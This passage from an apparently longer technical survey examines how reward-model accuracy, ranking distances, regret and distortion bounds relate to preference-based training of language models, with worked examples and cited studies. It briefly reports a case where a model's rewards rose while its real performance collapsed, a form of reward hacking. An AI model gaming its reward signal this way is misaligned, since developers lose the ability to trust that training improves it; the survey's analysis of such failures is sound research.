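A developer can also train the assistant with a reward model, making high-scoring answers more likely. The training objective usually penalises moving too far from the original model. Halpern and colleagues show that under the standard objective, ideal training would multiply the original probability of each answer by e^(β*r*) and rescale the results to add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

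Small scoring errors can therefore have large effects. Suppose a correct answer is originally ten times as likely as a false one, but the reward model scores the false answer one point higher. With β = 5, ideal training would make the false answer about 15 times as likely as the correct one.

In practice, training stops well short of this ideal, so its result is harder to predict because it depends on how quickly the assistant improves as well as on which answers score highest. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the correlation between pairwise accuracy and results was 0.75 for best-of-n but 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with worse results after training.

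Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models both ways. The language model they trained, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. The next table gives results for six of the reward models, which differ in the language model they were built from and in their preference data.

| Reward model's base and data | *RewardBench 2* score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
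| Llama 8B Instruct, Skywork and Tulu data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Skywork and Tulu data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Skywork data | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data (one pass) | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data (three passes) | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, reversed Tulu labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The Llama-based reward model scored highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling, yet training with it improved the language model by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues found that results dropped when the reward model and the language model had different origins, and when the prompts used to train the reward model differed from those used in PPO.

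Nine reasonably accurate reward models matched the language model in both respects. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the results after PPO all fell between 59.5 and 60.7. Across these nine models, benchmark scores correlated at about 0.7 with best-of-16 results and about −0.3 with PPO results. The negative correlation means little because the PPO results span only 1.2 points. The benchmark could be used to identify reward models bad enough to do harm, but not to rank the good ones for training.

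Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of using the reward model itself.

Razin and colleagues explain why even a perfectly accurate reward model can work poorly for training. Suppose an assistant almost always drafts *b*, *c* or *d*, each equally often. One reward model scores the five replies 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Another scores them 5, 3.01, 3, 2.99 and 1. Both rank the replies identically, so they have the same pairwise accuracy and pick the same reply from any set.

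The second reward model gives nearly the same score to all the drafts the assistant usually writes. The variance of its scores for those drafts is 10,000 times smaller than the first's, so training only weakly favors *b* over *d*. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on training time that is inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance. In the example, that bound would be about 22 times as high for the second reward model, other things being equal.

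For best-of-n, by contrast, they show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because it picks the best available draft however small the score differences are.

An experiment tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. The target was ArmoRM, a high-quality reward model. After one pass through the training data, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in target reward, while accuracy on the language model's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

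The negative correlation partly reflects the experiment's design, which included a perfectly accurate reward model built to have low variance. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with results. Early on, training with some imperfect reward models raised the target reward faster than training on the target itself. But that advantage may not last, because the gains from an imperfect reward model level off sooner and can turn into losses.

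Reward variance also depends on the language model, since different models write different drafts. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models and found that no single reward model was best for all of them, which a leaderboard with one score per reward model cannot show.

*R-Align* (2026) also found that pairwise accuracy is an unreliable guide to training results. It compared two language models acting as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar scores on pairwise benchmarks. A language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but one trained with RRM-32B received steadily higher rewards while its performance on other tests collapsed.

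*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) modifies the pairwise measure to give more weight to misordered pairs that would do more harm in training. Counting all errors equally can be misleading because some are harmless or even speed up learning. The weighted versions usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was still weak in some cases.

A good reward model also doesn't guarantee that the trained assistant will order answers correctly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often trained language models gave the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. On most common preference datasets, the models did so less than 60 per cent of the time. This is partly because people often prefer longer answers, which tend to have lower probabilities.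 On one dataset, adjusting for length raised the models' accuracy from 40–42 per cent to 53–54 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. When the trained model performed best on held-out data, it had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the original model ranked wrongly.

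The reason is that DPO's loss, the number that training minimizes, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point towards the preferred answer, so it can fall a long way before the order changes. Suppose the original model makes the rejected answer 22,000 times as likely as the preferred one, which is possible for long answers because their probabilities multiply over many words. The loss starts at 0.69, and with a typical setting (β = 0.1 in DPO's formula), it must fall below 0.31 before the model ranks the pair correctly.

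Ranking more pairs correctly doesn't necessarily produce better answers. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy rose along with the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answers to another model's. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

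## Why the number of wrong choices is not the value lost

M4 ranks the confident falsehood *e* first, and M5 ranks the best reply *a* last. They tie on both distances, with 4 discordant pairs and wrong picks from 15 of the 26 menus. But when they pick wrongly, M4 always sends the worst reply on the menu and M5 always sends the second best.

Regret measures this difference. It is the value of the best reply on the menu minus the value of the reply sent, both on the target's scale. Suppose the five replies are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. M4 loses 4 points on each of the eight menus that contain both *a* and *e*. It loses 3 on each of the four where *b* is the best alternative to *e*, 2 on each of the two where *c* is, and 1 on {*d*, *e*}, for a total of 49. M5 loses only 1 point on each of the eight menus that contain both *a* and *b*. It loses 2 on each of four menus, 3 on each of two, and 4 on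 {*a*, *e*}, for a total of 26.

The next table shows the total regret over all 26 menus for each of three value scales with the same target ordering.

| Model | Wrong picks | Values 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | Values 4, 3, 2, 1, −100 | Values 100, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 776 |
| M2 | 1 | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| M3 | 4 | 6 | 306 | 6 |
| M4 | 15 | 49 | 1,549 | 817 |
| M5 | 15 | 26 | 126 | 1,466 |

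M4 loses about twelve times as much value as M5 if a falsehood is very harmful, but M5 loses more than M4 if the best reply is far better than the rest.

M2 is the closest of the five to the target by top-difference distance. It gets only one menu wrong, {*d*, *e*}, but on that menu refusing is the only way to avoid a falsehood. With *e* at −100, this single mistake loses 101 points, almost as much as M5's 15 mistakes together.

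The loss can matter even if the menu is rare. Suppose *a* and *b* are both available for half of users' questions, and *d* and *e* are the only options for one question in a hundred. M1 then picks wrongly 50 per cent of the time and loses an average of 0.5 points per question, while M2 picks wrongly 1 per cent of the time and loses an average of 1.01 points.

### What an ordering leaves out

A better distance between orderings would not solve this problem, for the following reasons:

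1. An ordering contains no sizes, so every value scale that puts the options in the same order gives the same target ordering.
2. A number calculated only from the target and learned orderings is then the same on all of those scales.
3. If the learned ordering reverses *x* and *y*, the regret on {*x*, *y*} is the gap between their values, which can be any positive number without changing the target ordering.

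So once two strict rankings differ, no function of the rankings alone can set an upper limit on regret.

One response is to cap the difference in value between any two options. If the cap is *G*, a wrong pick loses at most *G*, so average regret is at most *G* times the share of wrong picks. On the scale with *e* at −100, *G* is 104. If all menus are equally likely, the limit on M2's average regret is 4.0, and the actual figure is 3.9. The limit is 60.0 for both M4 and M5, whose average regrets are 59.6 and 4.8. A designer who knows *G* therefore has a valid limit but can't use it to tell M4 from M5. Knowing *G* also requires information about the sizes of value differences, which the ordering doesn't contain.

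The comparisons that hold under any forecast of menus also hold on every value scale. M2 never loses more value than M3 or M4, and M1 never loses more than M5, because the two models in each comparison give the same wrong reply on the menus where both go wrong.

### Weighting by stakes

A designer could give *e* a large weight to try to account for stakes, but the weighted distance would still differ from regret. When a model sends *y* instead of *x*, the distance uses the sum of the two options' weights, whereas regret is the difference between their values.

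With four or more strictly ranked options, no option weights can make the number of wrong choices match the value lost. For any three options *x* > *y* > *z*, the weights of each pair would have to add up to the difference in value between them. The difference between *x* and *z* is the sum of the other two differences, so *y* must have zero weight. With four options, both middle ones would need zero weight, so choosing the worse of the two would count as no loss even though they differ in value.

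Weighting each menu by the largest possible loss on it doesn't work either, because the weight is the same whichever wrong option the model takes. With values of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the menus M4 gets wrong have a total weight of 49, which equals its regret. The menus M5 gets wrong also have a total weight of 49, but its regret is 26. This weighting also requires the designer to know the gap between the best and worst option on every menu.

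The weight on each wrong choice has to depend on both the option chosen and the best one available, so the weight has to be the regret itself. Calculating regret requires a value for every option, though the zero point and unit of those values are arbitrary.

Designers can work out these values by considering gambles. Suppose an assistant could either refuse or send a reply that has probability *p* of being *a* and is otherwise *e*. If the designers think the two options are equally good at *p* = 25 per cent, their judgement fits the evenly spaced scale. If they would send the reply only when *p* is above 97 per cent, it fits the scale with *e* at −100. People who agree on the order of the replies may still choose very different probabilities.

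A less demanding solution is to list the unacceptable replies and count separately how often the model sends one when it has an alternative. If only *e* is unacceptable, M4 does this on 15 menus, M3 on three, M2 and M5 on one each, and M1 on none. This count separates M4 from M5 without a full scale, but it gives the same weight to a falsehood sent in place of a refusal as to one sent in place of a correct answer.

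### Distances between reward functions

If the target comes with values, an evaluator can compare them directly with the model's scores. The comparison should ignore differences that don't affect any choice, such as every score being doubled or raised by 10.

Neither change affects Pearson's correlation ρ, and √((1 − ρ)/2) converts it to a distance that runs from 0 for equivalent scores to 1 for opposite ones. The next table shows this distance for the scale with *e* at −100. Each model scores its replies 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in its own order. The model in the first row has the target's order but the same even spacing as the others.

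| Model | Distance between scores | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| Target's order, evenly spaced | 0.37 | 0 |
| M1 | 0.37 | 8 |
| M2 | 0.56 | 101 |
| M5 | 0.57 | 126 |
| M3 | 0.70 | 306 |
| M4 | 0.92 | 1,549 |

Here the distance puts the models in the same order as their regret. The model in the first row always picks the right reply but still has a nonzero distance, and its scores would lead to bad decisions under uncertainty. They rank an even chance of *a* or *e*, worth 2 on the model's own scale, above a certain refusal, worth 1. On the target's scale, that gamble is worth −48.

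Unlike a distance between orderings, this one limits regret. Shift both sets of scores to an average of zero and rescale them so that their squares add up to 1. If the model picks *y* when *x* was best, its rescaled score for *y* is at least as high as its score for *x*. The target's rescaled gap between *x* and *y* can then be no larger than the two sets' disagreement about *x* plus their disagreement about *y*. It follows that

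regret on any menu ≤ 2√2 × distance × *s*,

where *s* is the square root of the sum of the target's squared values after the shift. In the example *s* is about 92, so a guarantee that no menu costs more than 10 points requires a distance below 0.039, or a correlation above 0.997. The limit is valid but demanding.

EPIC, which Adam Gleave and four co-authors introduced in 2020, extends this idea to tasks with many steps. A reward function for such a task gives a number for each step, depending on the situation, the action and the situation that follows. Two reward functions can look very different and still favour the same behaviour. For example, potential shaping adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for every step from *s* to *s*′, where Φ(*s*) is any number attached to situation *s* and γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. When the discounted rewards are added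 up, all the Φ terms cancel except −Φ of the starting situation, which no action can affect.

EPIC removes potential shaping by subtracting averages over fixed distributions of situations and actions. It then takes the Pearson distance between the results, which also removes differences of scale. For a single choice among replies, this reduces to the distance in the table.

EPIC's distance gives an upper bound on the regret from behaving optimally under the learned reward function, but only if the steps used for the comparison cover those that optimal behaviour would take. The bound loosens as optimal behaviour relies more on steps that the comparison rarely samples. Since EPIC doesn't use the environment's rules, it can also report a difference between two reward functions that disagree only about steps that never happen.

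*STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances that uses those rules. They cancel potential shaping, scale, and any change that moves reward between an action's possible results without changing its expected reward. The remaining differences affect how the reward function ranks policies, or ways of behaving.

A STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. If the learned reward function rates a second policy at least as high as a first, switching from the first to the second can lose at most a constant times the distance, as a share of the range of total rewards the environment allows. A large distance also guarantees that at least one such switch loses a substantial share of that range. The constants depend on the environment, and the calculation requires the probabilities of what follows each action. An evaluator can know these probabilities for a game or a simulated robot,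 but in a conversation they depend on what the user writes next.

### When only comparisons are available

A company that trains a model on users' comparisons doesn't see how much each user values an answer, and users may value the same answer differently. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much value training can lose as a result. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and the aim is to maximise average utility. Each user chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with β*u*(*x*) as the score of answer *x*, where *u*(*x*) is the user's utility for *x* and β measures how reliably users choose the answer they value more. At β = 5, a user choosing between answers worth 1 and 0 picks the better one more than 99 per cent of the time. If the answers are worth 0.01 and 0, the user picks the better one only 51 per cent of the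 time.

The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the model it produces, in the worst case over all possible groups of users. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had.

Noisy comparisons contain some information about how much more people value one answer than another, since people choose more consistently when the gap is large. But one comparison per user isn't enough to identify the best answer. Suppose β is 5, and 2.5 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The minority's strong preference then balances the majority's weak one, so every answer wins half its comparisons against every other. The special answer has an average value of about 0.025, compared with 0.010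 for the others, but the comparisons don't reveal which answer it is. If there are many answers, any method will almost always miss it.

Gölz and colleagues use examples of this kind to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when each user gives one comparison. This minimum is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. More reliable users make the worst case worse, because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel.

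Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this minimum. It looks for a policy whose answers users prefer, on average, at least half the time to those of any rival policy. The proof replaces the curved formula for users' choices with a straight-line limit. For utilities between 0 and 1, the probability of preferring *x* to *y*, minus ½, is at most

β × (*u*(*x*)/4 − ℓ*u*(*y*)),

where ℓ is the slope of the straight line from the start to the end of the curve, about 0.099 at β = 5. Let *x* be NLHF's answer and *y* the answer of the best possible policy. Since NLHF wins at least half the time on average, the average of this expression can't be negative. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times NLHF's, which is about 2.5 times at β = 5 and equals the minimum above.

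The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons and trains the assistant to score highly on it. Without a limit on how far training can move the assistant from the original model, the worst case is roughly β or more when β is large. It is at most the square of the minimum, so at most 6.4 at β = 5.

With such a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. The proof uses three answers, and a numerical version shows what goes wrong. Suppose β is 5 and users have these utilities:

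| Users | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 per cent | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 per cent | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average utility of *x* is 0.194 and that of *y* is only 0.03. But suppose *z* appears in the comparison data 150 times as often as either of the others. The scores of *x* and *y* then depend mostly on how they do against *z*. Both nearly always lose, but *y*'s few supporters give it a win rate of 3.6 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent for *x*, so the reward model scores *y* higher. If the original model almost never writes *z*, and training can't change the model enough to make *z* likely, the assistant can only write *x* or *y*. It writes *y*, and average utility is less than a sixth of what it could have been. At β = 10, a similar example loses more than 99 per cent of the achievable utility.

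The data mostly show how answers compare with *z*, but the assistant has to choose without it. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch and not from RLHF itself. In a representative range of settings, the distortion of a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards grows in proportion to β*B*, up to logarithmic factors. Here *B* limits the mismatch, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the original model's output. If the data come from the original model's answers, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible.

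The reply makes RLHF's worst case look much milder, but its results are still worst-case bounds and don't measure how much value RLHF loses in typical use. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give some evidence about ordinary preferences in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured the results on held-out ratings. For the group that fared worst, NLHF's average distortion was 1.28, and a method that gives different groups different answers reduced this to 1.08. Their theory predicts little loss when the members of a group share a favourite, because the assistant can serve that favourite without knowing how strongly each person prefers it. Choosing among four coffees is a much simpler problem than choosing among open-ended answers, though.

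A high distortion can also come with a small regret, because distortion is a ratio and regret is a difference. In the example where every answer wins half its comparisons, the best answer is worth 2.5 times as much as the others, but choosing another answer loses only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example with *x*, *y* and *z*, the loss is 0.164.

Collecting more information from each user can reduce the problem. If each person makes only one comparison, a group that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as a group split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that two comparisons per person are enough to tell such groups apart, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences. Response times can also indicate how strongly people feel.

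### When a person makes the final choice

The regret calculations assume that the user receives whatever the assistant picks. If the assistant offers a shortlist instead, a person can correct some of its mistakes, and some disagreements with that person's ranking even help. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that shortlists the top few items in its ranking, from which a person picks a favourite. The algorithm's ranking and the person's ranking can both contain random errors.

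In the simplest example, Alice has three routes to choose from. She identifies the best route 90 per cent of the time and otherwise mistakes the second best for it. A map service offers her only the best and the worst route. She never confuses those two, so she always takes the best one. The service's ranking puts the worst route above the second best, which is wrong by Alice's preferences, but a service that ranked the routes as she does would have offered her the two she confuses.

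Song and colleagues prove more generally that swapping two items in the algorithm's ranking makes the demoted item less likely to be the person's final choice and every other item more likely. They assume that the more pairs an error reverses, the less likely the person is to make it. The swap therefore helps if the two items are the person's least valued, because the person chooses the better items more often, but it does harm if the demoted item is the person's favourite.

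When only the favourite has value, the best assistant ranks it first and reverses everything else. For the five replies, that ranking is *a* > *e* > *d* > *c* > *b*. The worst ranking is *b* > *c* > *d* > *e* > *a*, which is M5. By Kendall distance, the best assistant is further from the target than the worst, with six discordant pairs against four. Counting wrong picks puts them in the right order, since the best assistant picks wrongly from 11 menus and the worst from 15, but it still makes the best assistant look poor.

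The effect of a swap in the middle of the ranking depends on the items' values and on how accurately the person ranks them. Another of their examples has four items worth 100, 2, 1 and 1. One algorithm has the person's true ranking, and the other swaps the second and third items. Each shortlists two of its top three items, and the person chooses between them. Suppose each algorithm offers its top two 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two pairs 10 per cent of the time. The person chooses using a ranking that follows the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to e^(−*K*), where *K* is its Kendall distance from the true ranking. The person then receives an average value of 65.0 when choosing alone, 67.5 with the first algorithm and 75.2 with the second. The second does better because it usually offers the best item with the third, which the person ranks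 above the best less often than they do the second.

Disagreement is harmful when the person makes many errors or when both swapped items are nearly as good as the best. In those cases, the swap loses more value by offering a worse item than it gains by avoiding confusion.

A shortlist can reverse the comparison between M4 and M5. Suppose each assistant offers its top two replies, and the user chooses between them with the same kind of errors. If replies *a* to *e* are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, an assistant with the target ordering offers *a* and *b*, and the user receives an average of 3.73. M4 offers *e* and *a*, which gives an average of 3.84 because the user picks *e*, the falsehood, only 4 per cent of the time. M5 offers *b* and *c*, which gives 2.73. But if *e* is worth −100, M4's average falls to −0.23.

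The assumption about errors matters even more. Under the Mallows model, people rarely confuse the best option with the worst. But a confident false answer can look like a correct one, and users often ask because they don't know the answer. If they can only guess between *a* and *e*, M4's average falls to 2 even on the evenly spaced scale. Disagreement about the worst options is more likely to help with routes or films, where people can usually recognise a bad option.

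One shortlist may also have to serve people with different preferences. If 99 per cent of users have one ranking and 1 per cent have the opposite ranking, maximising total utility means following the majority, and the minority may do worse than they would alone. Song and colleagues show that a small amount of randomness in the shortlist can sometimes benefit every group. An occasional unusual item is valuable to the few people who want it, and most others will ignore it.

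## When choices do not reveal the ordering behind them

To measure how far a model's preference ordering is from the target, an evaluator often has to infer that ordering from the model's choices. The inference goes wrong if the choices don't come from a single fixed ordering, or if the evaluator is mistaken about which options were available. It also goes wrong if the evaluator attributes a choice to the model's preferences when it reflects the model's beliefs.

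### When the menu changes what an option means

Choices come from a fixed ordering without cycles exactly when they meet two conditions. Someone who chooses an option from a menu must still choose it when other options are removed, and someone who chooses an option from each of two menus must choose it from the two menus combined. *A rational measure of irrationality* (Carpentiere, Giarlotta and Watson, 2023) uses these conditions as its standard of rational choice.

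*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Amartya Sen, 1993) gives cases in which reasonable people break the first condition. A dinner guest who can take the last apple or nothing politely takes nothing. If there is a second apple, she takes the one she declined before. An ordering that explained her first choice would have to rank taking nothing above taking that apple, which rules out her second choice. In another case, a person always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one, but if her host adds a large slice, she takes the medium one.

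An assistant that follows instructions can make choices that no preference ordering explains. Suppose a user asks for the best hotel that isn't the most expensive on the list, and the better hotels cost more. Given hotels at £60 and £90, the assistant recommends the one at £60. If the list also includes a hotel at £200, it recommends the one at £90. It has done what the user wanted both times, but no ordering can put the £60 hotel both above and below the £90 one. Sen concludes that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

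The usual reply is to describe the options more fully, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when another remains" are different options. The guest ranks the second above taking nothing and the first below it, so her choices fit an ordering again.

But redescribing options according to their menu can make any behaviour count as consistent. If an option becomes a new one on each menu, no option ever appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict. Five replies form 26 menus of two or more, and there are about 310 billion ways to pick one reply from each menu. Only 120 of these come from a strict ranking, but with unlimited redescription all 310 billion count as consistent.

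Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, leave the options as they are and add a list of norms, each of which forbids a particular option on a particular menu. The chooser must then pick the best permitted option. Bossert and Suzumura require only that the norms permit at least one option on every menu, so norms that forbid everything except what the person chose would explain any behaviour. They say they are offering a way to include norms in the theory, not defending arbitrary ones.

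Evaluators can avoid this problem by stating the norm before they look at the choices. In the hotel example, the instruction is written down, so they can remove the most expensive hotel from each list and check the assistant's choices among the rest. They could also allow one ranking for menus with a stated feature and another for menus without it. That permits at most 120 × 120 = 14,400 patterns of choice among the five replies, so a model could still easily fail the test.

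### Adding an irrelevant option

Some choices change with the options available even though no norm justifies the change. In the attraction effect, a candidate becomes more popular when someone clearly worse than them is added to the pool. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found this effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as earlier research had in human recruiters.

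Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, ran a much larger test, with 299,463 calls to a model called Jev. Jev takes a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each option rather than text. The tasks included sorting messages to a bank by what the customer wanted. For each message, Rajput and colleagues compared the odds between the right label and the strongest wrong label before and after adding a third label.

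Under a standard called independence of irrelevant alternatives, the third label should not change those odds. This is stricter than requiring a fixed ordering, because the odds can change while the same option still comes first.

Every kind of added label changed the odds between the two original labels. On messages where both originals had a real chance of being chosen, the odds typically shifted by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 in either direction, after allowing for random variation. Even an off-topic label that received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability had an effect. On the banking messages, Jev's top choice changed 5 to 6 per cent of the time for most added labels, and 15 per cent when the new label paraphrased the wrong answer. Some of those changes may be random or switches to the new label, which a fixed ordering allows.

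Rajput and colleagues also tested a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, which reads the whole list of options in its prompt. Its odds typically changed by a factor of two to three. A third system, which scores each option separately, had odds that changed by at most about 3 per cent. Reward models that score one answer at a time share this design, so they have a fixed ordering for any one prompt, but a model that reads all the answers together before choosing may not.

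Shifting odds are sometimes reasonable, though. Suppose a model assigns 60 per cent probability to a correct answer and 40 per cent to a false one, and someone adds a paraphrase of the false answer. If the odds between every two answers depend only on their original scores, the correct answer drops to 43 per cent because the false one now appears twice. Leaving the correct answer at 60 per cent and splitting the other 40 between the two false versions would be more sensible. Jev came close to this. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label to the list lowered the right label's average probability only from 65.6 to 64.0 per cent, whereas fixed odds would have lowered it to about 49.

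Comparing the labels also helped Jev choose correctly. When Rajput and colleagues instead asked it a separate yes-or-no question about each label, the other labels stopped affecting its scores, but it picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often.

Evaluators who ask a model only about pairs may not be able to predict its choices from larger menus. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) found that both of the models it tested violated independence. Probabilities calculated from their pairwise answers differed from the measured probability of choosing the right option by an average of 9 to 23 percentage points. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used pairwise choices to study twenty models from ten companies and found that many of their preferences were similar, but pairwise choices alone can't show whether those preferences would hold if a third option were added. *The Innate Economic Preferences of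 Language Models* (2026) takes the safer approach of testing the consistency conditions before treating a model's choices as stable preferences.

### Measuring choices that fit no ordering

Klamler's distance also applies to choices that fit no ordering. However, Carpentiere and colleagues, who corrected his axioms, argue that it distinguishes poorly between different kinds of behaviour.

They trace this weakness to two of the axioms. Betweenness makes distances add up along a line, and the other axiom makes the distance depend only on the menus where the choices differ. Together, these axioms force the distance to be a sum of separate scores, one for each menu, so calculating it never involves comparing a choice from one menu with the choices from another.

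Three models can all choose *a* over *b*, *a* over *c* and *b* over *c* when they see two replies at a time, and choose differently only when they see all three.

| Choice from {*a*, *b*, *c*} | Klamler's distance from the first model | New distance from the first model | New distance from the nearest ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| *c* | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Klamler's distance treats the last two models alike although, judging by their choices from pairs, one picks its second-best reply and the other its worst. Carpentiere and colleagues propose a "rational distance" that separates them. For each set of options, it assumes that the option the model chose from the full set would also be chosen from every subset containing it. For subsets without that option, it uses the model's actual choices. It then applies Klamler's distance within each set and adds up the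 results.

In the example, the three models agree on all the pairs, so only the full set contributes. A model that picks *b* from the full set counts as also picking *b* from {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*}. The first model picks *a* from both {*a*, *b*} and the full set, so the two models differ on those two menus, and each adds 2. A model that picks *c* from the full set counts as also picking *c* from {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*}, so it differs from the first model on three menus.

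The last column measures each model's irrationality as the distance from its choices to the nearest choices that a preference without cycles could explain. For the second model, the ordering *b* > *a* > *c* gives a distance of 2. For the third model, the nearest preference ranks *c* above *a* and *a* above *b* but leaves *b* and *c* unranked, which gives a distance of 3. If only strict rankings were allowed, the third model's distance would be 4.

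The rational distance also changes comparisons between ordinary rankings. For strict rankings of *n* options, it counts a menu of *s* options 2^(*n* − *s*) times, once for each set that contains the menu. M1, which swaps the two correct replies, is then at distance 54 from the target, and M3, which reverses the last three, is at 56, whereas their top-difference distances are 16 and 8. An evaluator who adopts the rational distance to handle irregular choices therefore puts much more weight on small menus, which may not suit the way people use the system.

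The new distance also violates betweenness, and Carpentiere and colleagues leave open which axioms would characterize it uniquely. It does not answer Sen's objection either. If *a*, *b* and *c* are a small, a medium and a large slice of cake, the second model in the table makes the same choices as a person who always takes the second-largest slice. That person gets an irrationality score of 2, the same as a model that follows no rule and has made a mistake.

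Models whose answers vary from run to run need a different standard. Carpentiere and colleagues use the random utility model, in which the chooser draws a strict ranking at random each time and takes the highest-ranked option available. Under this model, adding an option can lower the probability of the others but never raise it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which gave survey questions to language models, illustrates a violation. Asked how important family is, a model might choose "very important" with a probability of 84 per cent when "not at all important" is among the possible answers, but 75 per cent when it isn't. No random mixture of fixed rankings can produce this nine-point increase from adding an answer the model hardly ever chooses.

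### Mistakes about the menu

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) uses this example to introduce errors that arise when an observer is wrong about which options a person was choosing from.

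Their robot uses an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to larger menus. The probability that a person chooses *x* from menu *S* is

P(*x* from *S*) = e^(β*u*(*x*)) / Σ e^(β*u*(*y*)), summed over all options *y* in *S*,

where *u* is the value the person gives each option and β measures how reliably the person picks the better ones. The robot starts with several possible sets of values and uses the formula to work out which of them best explain a choice. If it puts the wrong menu into the formula, it can draw the wrong conclusion from a perfectly sensible choice.

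The five replies show how large this error can be. Suppose β = 1 and an evaluator thinks an assistant is equally likely to have the target's values (4, 3, 2, 1 and 0) or the opposite values (0, 1, 2, 3 and 4). The assistant has the target's values. The next table shows how confident the evaluator becomes of this after seeing a single choice.

| Reply sent | Actual menu | Assumed menu | Confidence with the actual menu | Confidence with the assumed menu |
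|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | {*a*, *b*} | all five replies | 73% | 98% |
| *d* | {*d*, *e*} | {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} | 73% | 5% |
| *d* | {*d*, *e*} | all five replies | 73% | 12% |

The mistake in the first row does no harm. The evaluator gives the assistant credit for rejecting *c*, *d* and *e*, which were not available, but the assistant would have rejected them if they had been. The opposite mistake, assuming that only *a* and *b* were available when all five replies were, lowers the evaluator's confidence from 98 to 73 per cent. Freedman and colleagues prove that gains and losses of this kind cancel out on average if the two mistakes are equally likely and the person would choose the same option from either menu.

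In the second row, the assistant refused because its only alternative was a falsehood. The evaluator mistakenly thinks the assistant rejected three better replies and chose the worst one available, so it becomes almost certain that the assistant's values are the reverse of what they are.

Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where a robot learned from demonstrated routes across a grid containing lava. They measured regret against a robot that was given the correct menu. Regret was highest when the assumed menu included the best route but the person's menu didn't, and the person's menu also contained routes missing from the assumed one. In those cases, regret averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7, while the two most similar kinds of error never produced regret above 1.7. Median regret was still zero in every category, because most mistakes about the menu didn't change what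 the robot did.

They suggest that an observer who isn't sure of the menu should assume a large one. In the third row of the table, including *e* on the assumed menu lets the evaluator see that the assistant avoided a falsehood, but the evaluator still ends up believing the wrong hypothesis.

Developers can log every draft an assistant chooses from, but the log records only which options were available, not which ones were considered. If a human annotator comparing three answers skips the longest, the data will show it as rejected even though the annotator never read it. When a language model writes a single reply without drafting alternatives, there is no record of other options, so an evaluator has to guess what else it could have written.

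### Choices, beliefs and values

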